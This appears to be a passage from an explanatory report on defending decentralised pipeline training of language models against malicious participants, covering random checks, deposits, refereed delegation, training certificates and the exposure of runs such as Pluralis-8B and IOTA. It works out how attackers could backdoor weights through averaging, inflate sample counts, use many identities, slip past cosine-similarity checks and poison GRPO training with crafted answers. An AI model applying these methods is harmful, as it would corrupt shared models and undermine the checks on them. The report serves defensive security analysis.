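Lu and colleagues also compared skipping with restarting every attacked iteration, and skipping gave a lower training loss at most points. Restarting wastes computation when attacks are frequent. If an attacker tampers with each attempt with probability r, an iteration takes 1/(1 − r) attempts on average, so it takes two when r is 50% and never finishes when r is 100%.

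### What full duplication costs

Each middle stage runs two sets of layers, so it needs roughly twice the computation and up to twice the memory. For the four-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, a stage would grow from about 18 GB to as much as 36 GB, so it might not fit on the cloud machines that Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest for that model, which have 24 GB of graphics memory. A project could cut the model into smaller stages, but would need about twice as many participants per pipeline.

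The scheme also adds traffic. Without the server, a stage sends three activations per microbatch instead of one. It sends its input and output to the next stage, and its output again to the stage after that. With the server, a stage uploads one activation and downloads two, but all the traffic passes through the server. Each microbatch also waits at every stage until the check is complete.

Lu and colleagues accept in the preprint that their defence uses more memory and makes training less efficient, but they do not report how many tokens per second their system processed. They compare robustness, efficiency and accuracy to an "impossible trinity".

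Dolatabadi and colleagues published the only speed comparison, which gives 6,483 tokens per second for the older system, which duplicates work, and 12,966 for their own method. The first figure is exactly half the second. They introduce the comparison with the word "conceptually", so they calculated the older system's speed rather than measuring it. They also describe a different arrangement, in which 160 of 320 workers only repeat the work of the other 160.

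Halving is still a sensible first estimate, since both arrangements do all the work twice. The true loss could be larger because of the waiting and the extra traffic. It could also be smaller if slow connections leave the graphics cards idle part of the time, as in the SWARM measurements. The cards could then do some of the repeated work during that idle time.

### Checking only a random sample

Checking a random 1% of messages would add only about 1% to the computation. In a grid with trusted machines between the stages, a trusted machine could sometimes send a worker's input to another replica of that stage, which has the same weights, and compare the two answers. It would do this only after the worker has answered, so the worker can't know beforehand which messages will be checked.

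If the project checks each message with probability q, an attacker gets n false messages past it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The average number of false messages up to and including the one that fails a check is 1/q. Suppose q is 1% and the attacker sends one false message per step:

- The attacker survives 50 steps with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61.
- It lasts 100 steps on average.
- If it tampers only in every tenth step, it lasts about 1,000 steps on average, but still sends only about 100 false messages.
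- If six such attackers start together and tamper in every step, it takes about 245 steps on average to catch the last one.

Dolatabadi and colleagues object that some attacks work before random checks would catch them. Checking often enough to meet this objection takes a lot of computation. To have a 95% chance of catching an attacker within five steps, the project would have to check 45% of messages, which saves only about half the computation needed to check everything.

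A project that catches an attacker can undo the damage by returning to a copy of the model saved before the tampering began. Repeating 100 steps of a 5,000-step run adds only 2% to the computation. It is harder to decide how far to go back, because a failed check doesn't show when the tampering began. If each message has a 1% chance of being checked, an attacker has a 5% chance of sending about 300 false messages before a check catches one. If the attacker sends one false message every ten steps, those 300 messages span 3,000 steps.

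The project could recheck the attacker's older messages if it had kept them. On the 8 × 16 grid, the activations passed between stages take up about 3 GB per step at 16-bit precision, and the activation gradients take up another 3 GB. A record of 1,000 steps would need about 6 TB. Saving the model regularly and regenerating the messages from the saved copies takes less storage but more computation.

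Repeating only the parts of training that look suspicious can make the checks more efficient, but also easier to predict. In Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 method that *Verde* discusses, the trainer saves intermediate versions of the model and the verifier repeats the segments in which the weights changed most. This assumes that honest updates are small. An attacker who knows the rule can keep its changes small as well, and researchers have since demonstrated practical attacks on the method.

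### A deposit stops cheats more easily than saboteurs

Random checks are much more useful against free-riders, who want to save money and would lose it if caught. Suppose each participant pays a deposit D and loses it if one of their messages fails a check. Faking a message saves the cost s of computing it. If 1% of messages are checked at random, cheating loses money on average when 0.01·D is more than 0.99·s, so the deposit has to be more than 99 times the saving.

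The deposit can be small. Dolatabadi and colleagues price a suitable cloud machine at $1.212 an hour. If a training step takes ten seconds, a worker that skips its whole calculation saves about a third of a cent, and a deposit of 34 cents would make that unprofitable.

For a 34-cent deposit, a saboteur can tamper with 100 steps on average. If the project runs 128 such machines and has to discard those steps, it loses about $43 of computing time. A larger deposit would deter some saboteurs, but also honest volunteers, who might lose it because of a rounding difference or a faulty chip. The project therefore needs a fair way to decide who is right when two participants disagree.

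### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

*Verde* describes a procedure called refereed delegation. If two parties run the same training job for a client and report different results, a referee with little computing power determines which one is wrong. The referee accepts the correct result as long as at least one party is honest, whereas a majority vote would need an honest majority. The procedure can't detect a false result if all the parties are dishonest and agree on it.

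In the first phase, the referee looks for the training step at which the parties first diverged. Each party sends the referee hashes of its weights and optimiser statistics at regular intervals. Suppose the run has 8,000 steps and each party sends 20 hashes, one for every 400 steps. The referee finds the first interval that ends in different hashes, and the parties repeat only that interval, with a hash every 20 steps. They then repeat the first 20 steps that end in different hashes, with a hash after each step. The repeated steps take about 5% of the original computation.

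Saving the state 100 times instead of 20 would reduce the repeated work to about 1%, but for a model with eight billion parameters it would increase storage from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

The second phase divides the disputed step into its individual operations, such as matrix multiplications, including those in the backward pass and the optimiser's update. The parties send hashes covering each operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation on which they differ. If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, they must prove that it came from the state or the earlier result they had agreed on. If only the outputs differ, the referee performs that operation itself, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

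In the earlier three-weight example, two parties might agree that θ₂ is 2 and h₁ is 1, but one reports 2 for h₂ and the other reports −2. The referee only has to multiply 2 by 1. It can ignore the loss, the gradients and all later steps.

### What would this look like in a pipeline?

*Verde* has each party run the whole program, which most participants in a pipeline lack the memory to do. But a project could use its second phase alone. If two replicas of a stage gave different outputs for the same input, a trusted machine could find the operation on which they differ and identify the wrong output. That would settle the dispute between stages 3 and 4 in the scheme of Lu and colleagues, provided the machine started from stage weights that the attacker had not altered.

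Late detection also does more harm in a pipeline. When two parties train separately, a dishonest one cannot damage the other's model, so the client still has a good result. In a pipeline, the honest stages have already trained on the false messages by the time the tampering is discovered, and the project has to repeat that part of the run. Dolatabadi and colleagues call checkpoint-based verification ineffective against the attacks they study, citing *Verde* as an example.

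### Why every bit has to match

A hash changes completely if a single bit of the data changes, so comparing hashes can't distinguish a tiny rounding difference from fraud. If two honest parties had different graphics cards, the referee would blame whichever party's results were rounded differently from those of the referee's machine.

*Verde* avoids this with RepOps, a software library that fixes the order of additions. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many terms. RepOps computes different entries in parallel but adds each entry's terms in the same order on every card. It also fixes the random choices, so two copies of a layer could use dropout and still agree, which the system of Lu and colleagues could not do.

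Giving up some parallel work makes training slower. The following figures compare RepOps with ordinary software, both at 32-bit precision:

| Task | Graphics card | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4, 16 GB | 258% |
| Training DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Training Llama 1B | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Training Llama 1B | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 8B through small added matrices | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

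Because two parties do the work, training Llama 1B takes about 3.3 times the normal computation on the A100 and 9.5 times on the T4. The difference is a disadvantage for volunteer projects, since the T4 has less memory and slower memory access. On the RTX 3090, a consumer card, matrix multiplication took 60% to 70% longer, but there is no figure for a complete training run.

The overhead is probably even higher compared with normal practice, because RepOps supported only 32-bit numbers in these tests, while large models usually train with 16-bit formats that are faster and need less memory. RepOps also worked on only one graphics card at a time. In a grid of replicas, it would also have to add up the workers' weight gradients in a fixed order. *Verde* leaves this, and pipeline parallelism in general, to future work.

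In an alternative method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), the training machine calculates at higher precision and records how it rounded the doubtful cases, so that a second machine can round them the same way. According to *Verde*, this makes training GPT-2 1.2 to 1.4 times slower and produces 18 MB of rounding records per step for the version with 1.5 billion parameters. The method also relies on hardware differences never reaching the digits that remain after rounding.

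### Certificates from the trainer

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduce the computation needed for checking by having the trainer produce evidence during training. After every update, their software records fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's statistics and the data, and signs them into a chain that nobody can edit later. It replays a random 1% of updates to check that the recorded calculation took place.

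To fingerprint the weights, the software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower matrix and hashes the resulting projection. An attacker can't swap a few weights between two updates without changing the projection, and would have to alter many weights together to leave it unchanged.

Training a model of 2.02 billion parameters, split across graphics cards, took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This overhead is far less than running everything twice would add. It was lowest when the cards spent much of their time communicating, as is typical in decentralised training.

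In tests, replaying a sample of updates detected undeclared training data close to 100% of the time whenever there was enough of it to poison the model. That result depends on the attack being spread over many updates. A single false update has only a 1% chance of being replayed, so the method is weaker against an attacker that makes one large change to its weights and then behaves honestly.

Liu and Sharma's method certifies a run by a single trainer who controls all the machines. In a pipeline, each stage would need its own certificate, and the project would have to check that the message recorded as sent by one stage matches the one the next stage received. The fast version of the method also relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computer and that the trainer supposedly can't copy or alter. This may be enough for a leaderboard of research models, one of its intended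 uses, but an anonymous saboteur would have time to reverse-engineer the program.

### Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for that assumption. It is a short piece of data that lets anyone check that a calculation was correct without seeing its private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a proof of training can cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update, and that software can combine the proofs of many steps into one certificate. In principle, a stage could attach a proof to every message, so the receiver would not need a copy of the sender's layers or an honest replica.

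The obstacle is that producing the proofs takes, by *Verde*'s estimate, at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself. *Verde* cites a system that needs about 15 minutes for one training step of a small network. At that speed, a single machine would need 52 days for 5,000 steps. Liu and Sharma cite a faster system that takes less than a second per update for ten million parameters, but they still consider such methods usually too slow to be practical.

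Training is harder to prove than inference. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) attributes this to the gradients, optimiser statistics and random sampling that a proof has to include. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes recent proofs of training as prototypes. Fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights is a more realistic target, and *VeriLoRA* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to fine-tuning language models.

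Some proofs require less computation because they certify only the result. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a proof that a saved model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation required doesn't grow with the number of training steps. This check could expose a ruined model, but a backdoored one would pass unless the auditor's inputs happened to include the trigger.

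Trusted hardware is an alternative to repeating the computation. Some data-centre processors and graphics cards can sign a statement about which program they are running, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A project could then accept messages only from machines that run the approved training software. But consumer graphics cards generally lack this feature, so the rule would exclude many volunteers. The project would also have to trust the manufacturer, and trust that a participant with physical access to the machine cannot extract the key.

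## How exposed are the decentralised training runs that exist?

Few public projects let strangers hold different parts of one model while it trains. Pluralis Research has done so in three runs, and the company Macrocosmos designed IOTA to do it on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for computing work. Most other well-known projects give every participant a full copy. In March 2025, Pluralis' *A Third Path* claimed that all decentralised training then worked this way. Pluralis had an interest in saying so, but *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) also describes two prominent runs, INTELLECT-1 and Templar-I, as requiring every participant to hold the whole model.

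| Run | What each participant holds | Parameters | What participants exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B (Pluralis, September 2025) | One stage | 7.5 billion | Activations, activation gradients, compressed weight gradients, some weights |
| Pluralis-8B (May–June 2026) | One stage | 8.6 billion | Activations, activation gradients, 5% of the weights every 20 steps |
| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | One stage | 13 billion | Activations, activation gradients, some weights |
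| IOTA (Macrocosmos, launch planned for June 2025) | One group of layers | 1.5 billion in early tests | Activations, activation gradients, weights, optimiser statistics |
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | The whole model | 10 billion | Compressed weight updates |
| Templar-I (Templar) | The whole model | 1 billion | Compressed weight updates |

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* also lists Nous Research, which runs the Psyche network, among the organisations that have trained models at scale this way. Nous's compression method, DisTrO, is for updates exchanged between full copies of a model. Petals, a volunteer network from 2022, splits models between strangers, but the layers the volunteers host stay fixed. Users can fine-tune small added parameters, so a false message can spoil one user's result but not the shared weights.

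In a run where each participant holds a full copy of the model, an attacker can falsify only its weight update, which is the case that robust aggregation covers. Such runs are also harder to join because of the hardware they require. For a large model, Quinque and colleagues give the example of a server with eight H100 graphics cards. That requirement excludes most volunteers and makes each extra fake participant expensive.

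### What Pluralis-8B checked

Pluralis-8B is the best-documented run of the exposed kind. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis split the model into seven stages and trained it for 40 days on about 500 billion tokens. In total, 330 contributor machines took part, with about 60 connected at a time. Anyone could apply if they had a suitable graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of RAM, a download speed of 200 Mbit/s and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds.

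Pluralis kept the most sensitive positions for itself. Its own machines ran the first and last stages, did all the averaging, and trained the model alone for the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps. It also ran four of its own machines at each of the five middle stages, alongside about twelve contributors.

A program called the Authorizer tested the hardware and connection of each machine that applied to join, checked that the machine was running an unmodified copy of the software, and issued a short-lived credential. Pluralis could exclude a machine by refusing to renew its credential. Other programs monitored the run for exploding gradients or a diverging loss.

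The Authorizer doesn't examine the messages that a machine sends after admission. In May 2026, while the run was under way, Pluralis' *Overview* listed defence against malicious participants as future work, "not yet implemented". SENTINEL, the monitoring system that Pluralis had published in March, was therefore not protecting the laboratory's largest public run.

The software check is a weak substitute. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* calls the similar check used for Node0 "a weak form of verification". A person who controls a machine may be able to pass the check with the approved program and then alter the program. Some of Agora's safety rules also run on the contributor's machine. One is supposed to shut the machine down if its gradients contain invalid values, but an attacker could delete that rule.

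### How Agora's design changes the attacks

Agora, the system behind the run, sends more work to faster machines, as SWARM does. If a worker answered three times as fast as each of its fifteen honest peers by skipping its calculation, it would receive 3/18 (17%) of the stage's microbatches instead of 1/16 (6%).

In Agora, altered weights can also spread directly to other machines. Each replica updates its weights from its own gradients, and the replicas then average a rotating 5% of the weights every 20 steps. In the earlier backdoor example, honest stages had a weight φ of 0 and the attacker wanted 5. Suppose one of sixteen replicas always reports 5 for φ, and ordinary training doesn't push the weight back. The first time the replicas average φ, they get 5/16, or about 0.31, and every honest replica adopts it. After eleven such averages, φ is about 2.5 in all the honest copies, including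 those of Pluralis. Each weight is averaged once every 400 steps, so this would take 4,400 steps, or about two and a half days at the run's speed.

The attacker might be able to do this much faster by overstating how many samples it processed. The average gives more weight to replicas that processed more samples, and in the published algorithm each worker counts its own. A worker that claimed fifteen times as many samples as each of the others would have half the total weight and bring φ to 2.5 in one round, unless the false count was detected some other way.

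These are calculations, not experiments. An attacker would still have to know which weights to change, which is difficult in pre-training because the model is new and the attacker sees only its own stage. But an attacker that only wanted to damage the model could report random weights.

Averaging so rarely also makes recomputation harder. Between averages, the replicas of a stage drift apart, so two honest workers return different results for the same input. Avraham and colleagues found that the replicas' weights typically differed by slightly more than the average of those weights had moved in 500 steps. For this reason, Agora sends each activation gradient back to the worker that ran the forward pass. A project that checked a worker by repeating its computation on another replica would have to tolerate these differences, or first copy the worker's current weights and verify how the worker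 had arrived at them.

### Has anyone attacked these runs?

Avraham and colleagues attribute the main disturbances in Pluralis-8B to lost machines and probable network trouble, and do not list sabotage as a cause. The training loss rose briefly near step 40,000, when many contributors left at once, and recovered within a few thousand steps. Snewin raises the possibility of a worker sending random gradients to save computation, but gives no example from Node0.

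This is weak evidence that nobody tampered. Without checks on the messages, a mild attack could look like a bad connection or a slow machine. The loss curve is some evidence against a severe attack, since Pluralis-8B stayed close to a centralised reference run, but that reference covers only the first 27,000 steps. If a later attack slowed training by a few per cent, there was no clean curve to compare it with, and a backdoor might not have affected the loss at all.

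### IOTA checks the work but opens every stage

In IOTA, anyone can register as a participant, called a miner, at any time, and a central orchestrator assigns each miner a layer. Miners also run the first and last layers, so a malicious miner could change the training text or falsify the loss. The studies of attacks on pipelines assume that an attacker can do neither.

The design includes a trusted participant, called a validator, that checks the calculations. It chooses a miner at random, copies its synchronised weights and repeats part of its work, including the updates. Miners don't know when a validator is watching them. They earn rewards in proportion to the number of backward passes they complete successfully.

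The validator compares its own results with the miner's by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the directions of two vectors match and ignores their length. An activation gradient multiplied by 1,000 has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the original, so this test alone would accept it. Oversized gradients did some of the worst damage in the experiments described earlier.

If all the numbers in an activation have about the same size, reversing 1% of the signs lowers the cosine similarity only to 0.98. That change badly slowed training in Dolatabadi and colleagues' undefended tests. To catch it, the check would need a threshold above 0.98. It would also need a separate test of length, because cosine similarity does not depend on length. Honest miners with different graphics cards would still have to pass both tests.

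IOTA's other proposed safeguard, which looks for miners whose randomly chosen paths have unusually high losses, was not part of the initial release. Quinque and colleagues describe the design as preliminary and tested that safeguard only in a toy simulation, so their results are little evidence of how IOTA performs against real attackers.

### Poisoning a run that exchanges only text

In some decentralised reinforcement learning projects, participants each train their own model on answers shared as text, and exchange no activations or weight updates. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed that a participant can poison the others' models by sharing answers that are correct but contain unwanted text.

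They studied GRPO, a method in which a model learns from several answers to the same question. A simple program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it has the right format and final result, and 0 otherwise. The answer's advantage is

A = (reward − average reward)/standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes every token in an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose an attacker solves an arithmetic problem correctly but starts its explanation with an irrelevant phrase. The program checks only whether the result is correct, so training reinforces the phrase as much as the arithmetic.

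The attacker gains nothing if every answer to the question is correct, because all the advantages are zero. If a share f of the answers receives a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, each correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − f)/f). Multiplying this by f gives the total push towards the correct answers, √(f(1 − f)), which is largest when f is one half. An attacker that supplies all the answers to a question should therefore poison half of them and fill the rest with nonsense, as Blagoev and colleagues also recommend.

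They tested the attacks with four participants, one of them malicious, who trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics or programming:

- The irrelevant phrase appeared in almost 100% of the honest models' answers after 40 rounds of training.
- A false equation, in which two and two make five, succeeded about 90% of the time.
- More than half of the honest models' programs imported a software library that the attacker could own.
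- Needlessly long answers taught the honest models to write more than twice as much, which would make them more expensive to run.

Robust aggregation would not help here, because the honest participants calculate the harmful updates themselves from the same poisoned text, so their updates would be similar. The defence has to examine the text, which is easier to interpret than an activation. Blagoev and colleagues tried two filters, one that checks how probable the received words are according to the participant's own model and one that uses a language model to judge the answer. The filters stopped every attack except the long answers, which are hard to distinguish from honest ones without a limit on length.

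The probability check works best when all participants have the same model. But in SAPO, a Gensyn method that Blagoev and colleagues cite as already in practical use, participants can bring different models.

### How many attackers can random assignment tolerate?

SENTINEL relies on the honest majority discussed earlier. Random assignment provides one at every stage with probability at least 1 − ε if

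b ≤ dp/2 − p·√((d/2)·ln(p/ε)),

where b counts the malicious workers, p the stages and d the replicas per stage. This condition follows in three steps:

1. A stage receives b/p malicious workers on average. To lose its honest majority, it must receive at least s = d/2 − b/p more than that.
2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a random sample strays from its average, puts the chance of this at one stage at no more than e^(−2s²/d).
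3. The chance that it happens at any of the p stages is at most p times as large. Setting p·e^(−2s²/d) to at most ε and solving for b gives the condition.

For 16 stages and ε = 5%, the condition gives:

| Replicas per stage | Workers in total | Malicious workers allowed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | No guarantee | – |
| 12 | 192 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 320 | 38 | 12% |
| 50 | 800 | 207 | 26% |
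| 100 | 1,600 | 528 | 33% |

The condition gives a guarantee only when d is greater than 2·ln(p/ε), which is 11.5 here. Small stages are risky because several attackers can easily end up in the same one by chance.

Trusted machines make a stage much less likely to lose its honest majority. Suppose 20 of the 60 contributors in Pluralis-8B had been malicious and Pluralis had assigned everyone at random. Pluralis ran four of its own machines at each middle stage, so a stage would have lost its honest majority only if at least eight of its twelve contributors were malicious. The chance of this happening at any of the five stages is below 5%. Without the four trusted machines, six malicious contributors would have been enough, and the chance would have been above 50%.

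An honest majority of contributors protects a training run only if the run has a defence that relies on that majority. In Pluralis-8B, a single malicious contributor could have sent false activations without anyone checking them.

### One person with many machines

Random assignment is useful because an attacker can't choose which stage its machines join. If participants could choose, an attacker would need only 50 machines to control half of a stage with 100 replicas. Those machines would be 3% of the 1,600 workers, whereas random assignment would tolerate 33%.

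One person can also register many times (a Sybil attack), so the number of machines in a run is a poor guide to the number of independent people. Node0 had 303 active participants but more than 1,700 graphics cards. In Pluralis-8B, the 330 contributor machines came from 208 internet addresses. Addresses only roughly indicate the number of people, but some contributors probably ran several machines. At the earlier price of $1.212 an hour for a cloud machine, eight machines cost about $230 a day, though Agora's requirement of 80 GB of system memory could raise the price.

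An attacker can also leave and rejoin until it gets the stage it wants. With 16 stages and random assignment, this takes 16 attempts on average for each machine. Agora instead sends newcomers to stages that are short of machines, which keeps the pipeline balanced but makes the assignment more predictable. Contributors left Pluralis-8B 607 times in about five weeks, or three to four times a day at each middle stage. An attacker that took every vacancy at one stage would have held eight places there within three days.

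An attacker's program that asked to join day and night would have had a good chance of getting in. The run was full and turned away 99.98% of requests to join, but most unsuccessful applicants gave up within minutes, while those who got in typically kept asking for hours.

Turnover could also let a small share of malicious applicants grow into a large share of the workers, if the attackers stay while honest contributors leave. Each contributor's place changed hands about ten times on average. If 10% of newcomers were malicious and never left, and honest departures were spread evenly over the places, attackers would hold about two-thirds of the places by the end. Their share would be lower if a few unreliable machines caused most of the departures, but it could still be large.

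A project could counter this by periodically moving every worker to a new random stage. In Agora, that would be slow. A worker that joins a stage downloads its weights, then spends 400 steps catching up before it receives any work and another 100 before its weights count in the average. At the speed of Pluralis-8B, those 500 steps take about seven hours.

An attacker with many identities can also defeat checks that compare two participants. In IOTA, two miners independently average each piece of a layer's weights, so a false average shows up as a mismatch between their results. Fifty miners form 1,225 pairs, each responsible for one piece. A person who controls 10 of the 50 would control both miners in 45 pairs, and could falsify 3.7% of the averaged weights without causing a mismatch. Quinque and colleagues argue that miners can't collude because each knows only its own pieces, but a person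 who runs several miners can compare their assignments.

### Deposits and trusted machines

A deposit for each machine would make extra identities more expensive, but the project could fairly keep the money only if it had proof of tampering. Pluralis-8B had no check that could supply such proof. It relied on accounts and credentials, which let the operator exclude a machine or its owner once someone had noticed the tampering. IOTA has a check, but the penalty in its design is the loss of future rewards, which would not deter a saboteur.

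Pluralis instead established trust by supplying machines itself. It ran 44 of the roughly 104 workers in Pluralis-8B, and the first and last stages alone accounted for 30% of the run's computing power. It also trained for 5,000 steps without outsiders, five times as long as the honest warm-up in most of SENTINEL's tests. A volunteer project without a wealthy operator would struggle to supply that many machines or train that long without outsiders.

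These arrangements make the operator hard to replace or check. Pluralis had machines at all seven stages that together held the complete model, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. Pluralis could have inserted a backdoor more easily than any contributor could.

Pluralis-8B could have run SENTINEL on the centralised relays that passed every activation and activation gradient from one worker to the next. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, Pluralis-13B (September 2026) replaced these relays with direct routing between participants. To use SENTINEL there, Pluralis would have to send copies of the messages to trusted machines, which would add traffic, or have the workers check one another, which would let attackers influence who gets banned.
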